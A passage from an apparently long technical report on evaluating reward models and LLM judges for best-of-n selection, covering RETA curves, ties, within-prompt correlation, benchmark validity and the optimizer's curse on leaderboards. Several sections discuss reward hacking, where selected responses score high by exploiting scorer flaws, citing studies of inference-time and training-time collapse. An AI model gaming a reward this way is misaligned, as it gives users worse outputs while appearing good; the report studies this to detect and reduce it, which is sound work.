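Chen and colleagues built another benchmark from MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that test skills such as reasoning and mathematics. They sampled 20 of these and labelled 256 pairs of replies to each, for $64.

Starling-7B again ranked first, and Ziya-7B, which had been eighth on the helpfulness prompts, came second. Several reward models did no better than random choice, and some did worse. The ensemble and the five-score model, which had looked competitive before, showed no clear benefit.

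Ziya-7B rises six places on RETA, almost as many as the seven RM5H-7B rises on MRR. Ziya-7B was already known to do well on MT-bench, so the change may reflect a real difference between the tasks. It may also be partly luck, since there are only 20 conversations. Either way, averaging over the top quarter does not keep a ranking stable when the prompts change.

### When the drop at the top is real

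Chen and colleagues plotted RETA for many values of η to show how quality changes towards the top of each reward model's ranking. A good reward model's curve should keep rising as η shrinks. Starling-7B did well across most of the range, although the much smaller Deberta-0.3B was ahead when η was above about 1/3. The curves for Deberta-0.3B, Ziya-7B and RM5H-7B fell as η approached zero.

RM5H-7B was at least as good as RMv3-7B down to η = 1/32 (eight of 256 responses) and worse below that. Chen and colleagues suggest that RM5H-7B may be more prone to reward hacking, in which a response scores high by exploiting a flaw in the reward model instead of by being good. If so, its low rank on first choices correctly reflected a fault, and it rose to second place because ranking by second choices skipped the responses where the fault showed.

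That explanation fits the data, but the curve and the table come from the same prompts and responses, so the curve is not separate evidence. The two results also conflict for Ziya-7B, whose curve turned down at the top even though its first choices had twice the MRR of its second choices. Deberta-0.3B fits the pattern better because its curve fell and its second choices were better than its first.

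Other experiments have found clearer declines. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) had a small Llama model answer grade-school mathematics problems and used a reward model to select among up to 512 answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. The 95% intervals were at most ±1.2 points, though they came from only three resampled runs. On hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

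Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by changing how the system selects a response. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so they subtract a penalty from the response's score. With this penalty, accuracy on the grade-school problems was 81.1% at 512 candidates. A benchmark that ignored the top-scored response could have missed both the original fault and the improvement.

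#### A fault in the top few per cent

A flaw in a small part of the ranking can still determine what users receive. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made the scorer correct except among its highest scores, where better responses got lower scores. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the selected response rose and then collapsed. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5%, a less greedy selection rule gave about 10% higher quality with roughly 50 or more candidates.

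RETA at η = 1/4 gives little weight to such a fault. The table shows how much of each metric comes from the scorer's top-ranked responses.

| Metric | Weight on the scorer's top 1% | Weight on the scorer's top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| RETA, η = 1/4 | 4% | 20% |
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | 47% | 96% |
| Best-of-256 | 92% | over 99.9% |

If the top 1% of responses were all terrible, RETA at η = 1/4 might barely change, while a company using best-of-256 would be giving nearly all its users terrible responses. This is the main objection to RETA, because a company that ships only the first choice needs to know how good that choice is.

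The same problem arises in training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when developers train a language model against a flawed reward. In the paper's formula, a response at percentile u of the reward model's ranking has weight proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β lets training move further from the original model. Near the top, this is close to the weight for best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/β. If the reward model ranks the highest-quality responses in reverse order, results can look acceptable early in training and collapse later. If it ranks only the top 10% correctly, results soon come close to the best possible.

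Reward models may also be least accurate on high-quality responses, where accuracy matters most. Zhang and colleagues scored responses with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Their initial rubrics agreed with the reference judge on 66% of pairs from a weak model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. Refining the rubrics by comparing excellent responses raised the 40% to between 46% and 49% and delayed the point at which further training made the language model worse.

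#### Small samples in a robot experiment

Evidence of a decline needs the same scrutiny as evidence of an unstable ranking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot model in simulation. The model proposed up to 75 candidate actions at a time, and a deliberately inaccurate physics simulator was used to choose among them. On one group of tasks, the share of attempts completed safely fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the fall is only about 1.4 standard errors. Khattar and colleagues also chose this group because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 tasks, safe completion with the inaccurate simulators rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75.

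Replaying saved decisions with different numbers of candidates gave firmer evidence. In this test, the system chose only among actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe actions it selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Because the situations and candidates were the same, this comparison is much less noisy than one between separate sets of attempts.

### Measuring the response that users receive

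An evaluator can partly answer the objection by choosing a smaller η on the RETA curve. For a system that uses best-of-64, η = 1/32 is a reasonable match, because responses in the top 1/32 have almost the same average percentile as winners among 64 candidates. But only eight of the 256 labelled responses are in the top 1/32, compared with 64 in the top quarter. With a weak scorer, this makes the noise from the responses nearly three times as large. Chen and colleagues also note that their curves become noisier as η shrinks.

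At the same depth in the ranking, RETA is no steadier than a well-estimated best-of-n score. The table compares the effective numbers calculated earlier for a pool of 256 with the number of responses in a top fraction of the same average depth.

| Best-of-n score | Effective number of responses | Matching top fraction | Responses in that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | 111 | 2/5 | 102 |
| n = 16 | 30 | 2/17 | 30 |
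| n = 64 | 7 | 2/65 | 8 |
| n = 256 | 1 | 2/257 | 2 |

The top fraction η = 2/(n + 1) of responses has the same average percentile as the best-of-n winner, so η = 1/4 corresponds to n = 7. RETA at η = 1/4 is steady because it includes responses far down the ranking, and a best-of-7 score would be about equally steady. Chen and colleagues' ranking test is at the other extreme because it grades only the top response of the 256 they labelled.

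A company that uses best-of-16 therefore has little reason to replace its quality measure with RETA. It can label a larger pool, estimate the best-of-16 score directly and report the uncertainty. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues) extends this approach to cases where the evaluator can sample responses but cannot obtain their probabilities from the language model. The method gives valid confidence intervals in large samples even if the model used to predict quality is wrong. It can also choose n by the lower confidence bound on the improvement over no selection, which favours values of n whose benefit is well established.

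Best-of-256 has no such easy solution, because a pool of 256 provides only one useful response per prompt. The evaluator must use more prompts or a larger pool, or measure something slightly different. In that case, RETA at η = 1/4 is a reasonable first filter for discarding weak reward models, as long as a separate test of the top-scored responses follows.

#### Changing the selection rule

A company can also change its product to match the steadier metric. If the system picks at random from the reward model's top quarter of responses, the average quality of that quarter is exactly the expected quality of what the user receives. Chen and colleagues suggest using the RETA curve to find the best fraction to select from. Picking at random limits the damage from a fault at the very top of the reward model's ranking, but it sacrifices quality if there is no fault. In the normal model, a random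 pick from the top quarter gains only 45% as much over an unselected response as the best of 256 does.

Soft best-of-n usually picks a high-scoring response, but not always the highest-scoring one. Khalaf and colleagues found that it could avoid the decline in quality when they tuned its randomness using reference scores. In the robot experiment, it raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% under one kind of simulator error and from 47.8% to 52.2% under another. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so the gains are about 1.5 standard errors if the attempts are independent. The gains also come from the best of several settings.

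#### Evidence for metrics based on the top choice

Larger benchmarks suggest that a metric based on the top-scored response can be useful. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) used 1,865 prompts, compared with 100 in the ten-model experiment. In most of the benchmark, a reward model gets credit for a prompt only if it gives its highest score to the one correct response out of four. RewardBench 2 tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and their performance when selecting among 16 responses on other tasks. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so this result doesn't show that the benchmark can separate models of similar quality.

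Fudan NLP Lab's *RMB*, another reward-model benchmark, covers 49 kinds of real-world use and includes a best-of-n test set. The lab reports that results on this test set correlated more strongly with the reward models' usefulness in later tasks.

A good selection score is less informative when the reward model will be used for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similar results. Some with high scores did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. Chen and colleagues left the relation between RETA and training results for later work, so a developer choosing a reward model for training would still need to run at least a small training experiment.

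## Whether a scorer can tell the responses to one prompt apart

A judge can agree well with the reference scores across a whole dataset and still choose at random among the responses to one prompt, as in the earlier example of four responses with the same top mark. Splitting each of the judge's scores into two parts lets us measure this problem.

### Prompt averages and deviations

Each score a judge gives equals the judge's average score for that prompt plus the response's deviation from that average. In this invented example, a judge scores two responses to an easy prompt and two to a hard one.

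| Prompt | Reference score | Judge's score | Judge's average for the prompt | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 80 | 81 | −1 |
| Easy | 7 | 82 | 81 | +1 |
| Hard | 4 | 40 | 41 | −1 |
| Hard | 2 | 42 | 41 | +1 |

The overall correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores is 0.91, yet the judge picks the worse response both times. Adding 20 points to both scores on the easy prompt would change the overall correlation but not the choice, because only the deviations determine which response the judge picks. The within-prompt correlation, which is the ρ in the earlier variance formula, compares the judge's deviations with those of the reference scores, and here it is −1. RETA also depends only on how the scorer orders responses within each prompt.

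The overall correlation combines the two parts:

overall r = √(B₁B₂) × r between prompts + √(W₁W₂) × r within prompts

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the variance in judge scores and reference scores, respectively, that come from differences between prompt averages. W₁ and W₂ are the remaining shares, which come from differences among responses to the same prompt. If most of the variance is between prompts, the within-prompt correlation hardly affects the total correlation.

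### A GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses, three from Llama-3.3-70B (two of them with the same instructions) and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg doesn't explain who or what assigned them.

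The correlation was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula, prompt averages contributed 0.41 to the overall correlation and deviations from those averages only 0.06, so a judge that couldn't tell the responses to a prompt apart would still have reached 0.41.

To measure how useful the judge was for selection, Landesberg calculated the share of the possible gain that it captured:

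captured share = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best response − random pick)

The judge captured 21.0% of the possible gain in average reference score, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

In the normal model, a scorer gains ρσeₙ over a random pick and a perfect scorer gains σeₙ, so the captured share equals ρ for any number of candidates. The model therefore predicts a share of 27%. Landesberg suggests that ties and other departures from the model explain the shortfall.

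#### Five other judges

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

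The captured share was within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as the normal model predicts. The overall correlation was always higher than the within-prompt correlation, but it ranked the five judges in the same order as the captured share did. So the overall correlation can overstate the gain from selection and still rank judges correctly, at least when the judges score the same responses and differ as much as these five did.

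The overall correlation is a less reliable guide across different settings. In a separate test with GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 but captured only 2% of the possible gain. Rescaling can also raise the overall correlation without improving selection. Landesberg adjusted the five judges' scores with a curve that never reversed their order. The adjustment raised the overall correlation by an average of 23% but slightly lowered the captured share, by 0.3 points.

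The choice of responses also affects these measures. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main experiment, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its captured share from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

Best-of-n candidates usually all come from one model, which may make them harder to tell apart. Landesberg tested this setup with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and found a captured share of only 2.2%. But the test had 24 prompts, and scaling up the uncertainty from the main experiment gives a standard error of about 16 points, so the result is compatible with the 29% that the within-prompt correlation would predict.

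### Ties and how to break them

GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of the pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16%. In 99% of a sample of 500 prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score. GPT-5's coarse scores are a likely cause of these ties, and another may be that the responses came from the same model with the same instructions.

To test whether coarse scores explained the poor selection, Landesberg rounded them to 20 levels. The captured share stayed at 20.7% on the prompts used for this test, but this is weak evidence because the original scores already had about 20 values and rounding could hardly change them. A simulation is more informative. With the same underlying noise, continuous scores captured 57.6% of the possible gain, 20 levels captured 54.9%, and five levels captured 40.8%. Using 20 levels would therefore lose little of the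 gain if the judge used the whole scale. GPT-5's scores probably clustered on a few values.

#### The noise from a random choice

When several responses share the top score, a common solution is to pick one at random, which adds noise unrelated to the prompts, the responses or the judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives the same top score to answers A and B, whose reference scores are 9 and 5. The best-of-4 score is then 9 or 5 with equal probability, a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 100 such prompts, random tie-breaking alone gives the mean score a standard error of 0.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two entrants with independent tie-breaks is 0.28 points, so rerunning the evaluation could reverse their order.

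Averaging the reference scores of the tied responses removes this noise. In the example, the evaluator records 7 every time, which is also the expected result of a random choice. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't remove the noise, because another seed could give a different ranking.

Averaging also reduces the noise from sampling responses. If three responses tie, the evaluator records their average quality instead of the quality of one, which cuts this part of the variance to about a third. A judge that produces many ties can therefore have a fairly precise best-of-n score, even though it chooses little better than chance.

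#### Different rules on different benchmarks

Malik and colleagues found that language models used as judges often give several responses the same rating, so RewardBench 2 splits the credit for ties when judges rate responses separately. A judge gets half a point if the correct response is one of two tied for first place, and a quarter of a point if all four responses tie.

Other benchmarks count a tie as a failure. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of responses in different styles, requires the correct response to score strictly higher than the others. When Qwen2.5-7B rated each response separately, it was right on 43.8% of pairs and 20.0% of best-of-4 choices, below the 50% and 25% expected from random guessing. Ties are the likely reason, because the same model reached 66.8% and 43.8% with another scoring method. A judge that gives all four responses the same score would get 25%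 under the RewardBench 2 rule and zero under this one, so the tie rule can change how judges rank.

When responses tie, some programs pick the first one. If the dataset lists the correct response first, a judge that gives every response the same score will appear perfect.

An evaluator can also reduce ties by scoring each response several times. In Landesberg's sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. The judge picked the best response three percentage points more often.

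### Comparing responses directly

Landesberg also showed GPT-5 two responses at once and asked which was better. Across 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the captured share rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made both methods look better. But on the 3,662 pairs where GPT-5's separate scores tied and the reference scores did not, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate, so GPT-5 could often distinguish responses it had scored the same.

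These gains are for a choice between two responses. With four responses, there are six comparisons, and the judge picks the response that wins the most. Landesberg first combined the comparisons already available for 3,741 prompts, which raised the captured share from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons. In a stricter test with all six, comparing responses directly did worse than scoring them separately and used at least twice as many tokens.

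| Judge | Prompts | Captured share, separate scores | Captured share, six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Scaling the uncertainty from the main experiment to these samples gives standard errors of about 8 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 12 for GPT-5, so chance could explain either difference. But GPT-5's 79.8% is more than four standard errors above the 21.0% in the main experiment, so the responses or reference scores probably differed. Until someone runs a larger test, the advantage of direct comparison is well supported only for pairs.

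### Whether benchmarks predict best-of-n results

Running best-of-n on many tasks takes a lot of compute, so developers would like a benchmark that needs less and ranks reward models in the same order. To test a benchmark, researchers correlate its scores with best-of-n results across a set of reward models. How much they can conclude depends on the number of models. The table shows the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.7.

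| Reward models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 15 | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 113 | 0.59 to 0.78 |

These intervals assume that the models are independent. Models with the same base or training data provide less information than their number suggests.

#### RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations

RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results was measured across 113 reward models, which gives a confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91. Many of these models are variants that Malik and colleagues trained, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, the benchmark clearly separates good reward models from bad ones. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.87 means that both rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 84% of the time, but less often if the models are similar in quality.

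The correlation also varies by domain. Scores on the factuality questions correlated most strongly with best-of-16 results, and scores on the mathematics questions correlated especially well with results in mathematics and coding. The correlation was weaker for the questions about staying on topic and about equally good answers, perhaps because none of the seven best-of-16 tasks directly tests those skills.

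All the best-of-16 responses came from a fairly weak language model. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, but too many of those models' responses were correct, which left the reward models little to distinguish. The 0.87 may therefore not apply to a stronger model on the same tasks.

Malik and colleagues published detailed results for 17 of their reward models, including scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE tests whether a reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones, and the other tests whether its scores match human preferences. The correlations below, calculated from those results, depend heavily on the two weakest models.

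| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16, 17 models | Without the two weakest |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Some of the reward models were deliberately bad, trained on data with the preferences reversed. Any reasonable benchmark can identify these. Among the other 15, one model scored 65.8 on RewardBench 2 and another only 41.4, but the second did slightly better at best-of-16. The top three models were the same on both tests, in the same order. PPE's correlations are higher, but with 15 models the intervals overlap too much to show that it is the better predictor. PPE's correctness part also has an advantage because it shares two tasks with the best-of-16 test.

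#### RMB and a benchmark of cultural knowledge

Fudan NLP Lab found that RMB's best-of-n questions are generally better predictors than its pairwise questions. The lab tested this by having reward models choose among five responses. It included only reward models that output a single number, and its leaderboard lists eight of those. With about eight models, even a correlation of 0.7 could be due to chance, and a difference between two correlations is much harder to establish.

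The two kinds of question also rank models similarly. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, their rank correlation is 0.93 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness. Most of the disagreement on harmlessness comes from two models that have exactly the same score on both kinds of question, which may be a copying error. Without those two models, the harmlessness correlation is 0.91. Zhou and Li found that best-of-4 accuracy was much lower than pairwise accuracy, but the 11 models in their main comparison had the same order on both.

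Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, introduced a benchmark covering ten cultures. They also used 20 reward models to choose among 16 responses on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge. The models' scores on the new benchmark had strong positive rank correlations with the test results, while their scores on a translated general-purpose benchmark had weak ones. Twenty models are enough to show that a strong correlation isn't due to chance, but too few to measure it precisely or to rank models with similar scores. The contrast suggests that a benchmark predicts results better when it covers the same subject as the task.

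#### Comparing the metrics themselves

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of metric matters by training ten reward models on data with different shares of the preferences reversed. Each model in turn provided the reference scores for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. They measured the captured share under best-of-n for each pairing and checked how well other metrics predicted it. All but the last metric below used five responses per prompt.

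| Metric | Rank correlation with captured share |
|---|---|
| Best-of-5 score | 0.666 ± 0.020 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.665 ± 0.016 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 ± 0.015 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 |
| MRR | 0.650 ± 0.018 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 |

MRR and NDCG predicted the captured share about as well as metrics that use every pair of responses. The differences are smaller than the reported variation, so this experiment gives no reason to reject either metric as a predictor of best-of-n results. However, the 90 pairings involve only ten models, which differ mainly in how much of their training data was reversed. The metrics might differ more clearly on reward models with more varied faults.

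When Wen and colleagues kept the total number of responses fixed, using more responses per prompt generally predicted best-of-n results better than using more prompts. The advantage shrank as the test set grew.

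## The optimizer's curse

The top score on a leaderboard is usually too high, even if each score is unbiased, meaning right on average.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. An executive who always picks the investment with the highest estimated value will, on average, earn less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that the winner's curse in auctions is mathematically similar. A company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

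### A short proof

Give each option a true value μ and an unbiased estimate V. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the result with two inequalities:

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than w. Over many repetitions of the test, the right-hand side averages zero, because b is the same option every time and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side, the error in the winner's estimate, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if another option ever gets a higher estimate than b.

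The proof does not assume that the errors are normal, independent or equally large. These properties affect only the size of the overstatement.

### How large the overstatement is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. The average is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. These averages are the values of eₙ in the earlier formula for the best-of-n score.

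On a leaderboard, the size of the optimizer's curse depends on the standard error of the scores. If ten equally good models each have a standard error of 0.2 points, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.31 points. Testing on four times as many prompts would halve this overestimate.

Real models differ in quality, which makes the overstatement smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated the choice among three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their published figures were wrong, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them.

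| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Overstatement, 2006 | Overstatement, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

According to the correction, the mistake in the 2006 figures came from an error in the simulation model. The figures closely match the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's true value, but the correct calculation subtracts the chosen option's true value. With Δ = 1, the chosen option's estimate averages 1.22, only 0.22 above the best option's true value of 1. But the choice is wrong 27% of the time, so the chosen option's true value averages 0.68 and the expected disappointment is 0.54.

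Errors that all the options share make the overstatement smaller. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the overstatement averages zero.

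Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, shows that if errors are normal and every pair has correlation r, the winner's score is overstated by √(1 − r) times as much as with independent errors. Testing all models on the same prompts creates this kind of correlation, because an unusually easy set raises every score. With r = 0.75, the winner's score among ten equally good models is on average 0.77 standard errors too high, compared with 1.54 with independent errors.

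### Pulling each estimate towards a common mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the evaluator would have expected before the test. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes their description of the method. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how much true values vary, and uses Bayes' rule to update it with the estimates. If true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation s, the adjusted estimate is

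m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The fraction is the weight on the test result. It is close to 1 for a precise test and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose true scores on a benchmark average 70 with a standard deviation of 2, and three models score 76, 74 and 69. The table shows their adjusted scores when all three have a standard error of 2 and when their standard errors differ.

| Model | Score | Adjusted, equal noise | Standard error, unequal noise | Adjusted, unequal noise |
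|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 73.0 | 4 | 71.2 |
| B | 74 | 72.0 | 1 | 73.2 |
| C | 69 | 69.5 | 2 | 69.5 |

If all the scores are equally noisy, each moves halfway to 70, so the order cannot change. But if model A's score is noisier than model B's, A's might move 80% of the way to 70 while B's moves only 20%, which puts B first. This could happen on a real leaderboard if A had answered far fewer prompts than B.

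If the prior is right, the adjusted score is the model's expected true score given all the data. Choosing the model with the highest adjusted score then causes no disappointment on average, because the adjustment already accounts for all the data used in the choice.

Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. One answer is to estimate it from the scores themselves, since their observed variance is the variance in true quality plus the variance of the errors. A comment on the LessWrong post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of the number inside. One label reads 50 and has almost no error. The other nine read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, each with an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die.

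These nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so each label gets a weight of 7%. The label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, slightly less than the reliable 50. All nine boxes actually held 45 coins. Nine labels are too few to estimate the variance precisely, so an evaluator with so little data should treat the adjusted values as rough.

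Ben-Haim also describes a method that needs no prior. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable score and picks the model whose score exceeds it by the most standard errors. In the example with unequal noise and a minimum of 70, A's score is 1.5 standard errors above the minimum and B's is 4, so B is the safer choice. If the minimum is above 73.3, the method picks A.

### Where the curse affects best-of-n

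In best-of-n sampling, the scorer's values determine the choice, so whether the curse applies depends on which number the evaluator then reports.

The scorer's value for the selected response is too high on average. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a scorer estimates it with unbiased, independent errors and a correlation of 0.9. In the normal model, the winner among 16 responses scores 3.9 points above the average, but its true quality is only 3.2 points above. The overstatement is larger for weaker scorers.

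Using more prompts does not reduce this error. In 2007, Gelman and two colleagues used decision trees to study the same problem, in which someone faces many situations, picks the option that looks best in each, and averages the estimates for the chosen options. Each choice adds an upward error, so the errors don't cancel in the average. In best-of-n, the prompts are the situations and the responses are the options.

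A best-of-n score based on independent reference labels does not have this bias, because the labels are not used to choose the output. Biau proves a more general result for large samples. If every candidate estimate approaches the truth when chosen in advance, so does an estimate chosen on one sample and recalculated on an independent one.

Independence is a strong condition when the scorer and the source of the labels are both language models, because both may overrate long or confident answers. Another of Biau's formulas implies that, in a normal model, the overstatement is the product of eₙ, the standard deviation of the label errors, and the correlation between those errors and the scorer's values. With a correlation of 0.2 and a label-error standard deviation of 1 point, a best-of-256 score would be 0.57 points too high, regardless of the number of prompts.

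The curse also arises when an evaluator computes unbiased best-of-n scores for many values of n and reports the highest. Suppose seven values of n work equally well, each score has a standard error of 0.2 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the scores use the same labels. The highest score is then about 0.09 points too high on average. This bias is small but may exceed the gap between two close entrants. Choosing n on half of the prompts and reporting the score on the other half removes the bias.

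### The best prompt for each model

Benchmark results for embedding models depend on the wording of a short instruction, which the developer chooses on some leaderboards. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models on 11 datasets. Three language models wrote the instructions, and each dataset had 38 to 45 of them after near-duplicates were removed.

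The standard deviation of the scores across instructions was usually 2–6% of the mean, but it was 30–45% for some combinations of model and dataset. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then simulated a leaderboard. When bge-large used its best instructions and the other models kept their default ones, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model used its best instructions and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which was last with the default instructions. The second simulation gives an upper limit, because developers on a public leaderboard can't choose their rivals' instructions.

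Most of the models had official scores above their own median across instructions, which would happen if developers reported whatever had worked best, even with no intent to mislead. But some official scores were low, such as those of the BGE models, which were near the bottom of the range on several datasets.

Some of the gain from a better instruction may be real, since users can copy an instruction that suits the model and get the same benefit. The optimizer's curse accounts only for the part of the gain that comes from luck on the test data. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen chose and scored the instructions on the same data, so their simulation doesn't separate real gains from luck. With 40 equally good instructions and independent errors, the highest score would be about 2.2 standard errors too high. The true figure is probably lower because all the instructions are tested on the same items.

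New test items can separate real gains from luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for use after a developer has searched for good prompts and kept a shortlist. SIREN repeatedly splits a fresh set of test items in two, uses one part to set each prompt's weight, and measures the weighted result on the other. In experiments with 11 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, reporting the winning prompt's original score could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether tuning the prompt had beaten the default.

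However, SIREN's weights differ only slightly between prompts. Under the setting in the main experiments, two prompts with accuracies of 70% and 60% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and may be well below what a developer gets by deploying only the best prompt.

### The best of several private variants

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the highest-scoring one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, which rates models based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous responses. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. The abstract of the paper's conference version describes a provider that tested 27 variants and then published one that ranked second.

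Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, to see how far ratings could differ by chance. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The reported intervals of roughly ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11 for each rating, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who published only the higher of two such ratings would gain about 6 points on average without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests that some of the difference was real.

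Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, disputed how much private testing helps. Its own simulation of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each found a gain of about 11 points. Singh and colleagues had reported far larger gains from a simulation, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that Singh and colleagues' simulation combined real differences between variants with sampling noise. It argues that helping a developer find a better variant is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that only the sampling noise creates a false advantage.

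That distinction is correct, and it makes the gain from luck much smaller than 100 points. Arena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would give a developer with 27 identical variants about 10 extra points. A standard error of 11, as in the Aya-Vision-8B test, would give about 21. The advantage therefore depends heavily on the number of votes.

New votes reduce the bias because they were not used to choose the variant. If Arena pools all votes, a model with 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after still has 60% of the original overstatement. With 27,000 later votes instead, it has 10%. A rating based only on later votes would have none. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several variants privately, but Arena marks a rating from private testing as preliminary until the released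 model has enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every private result.

#### When nobody knows the number of variants

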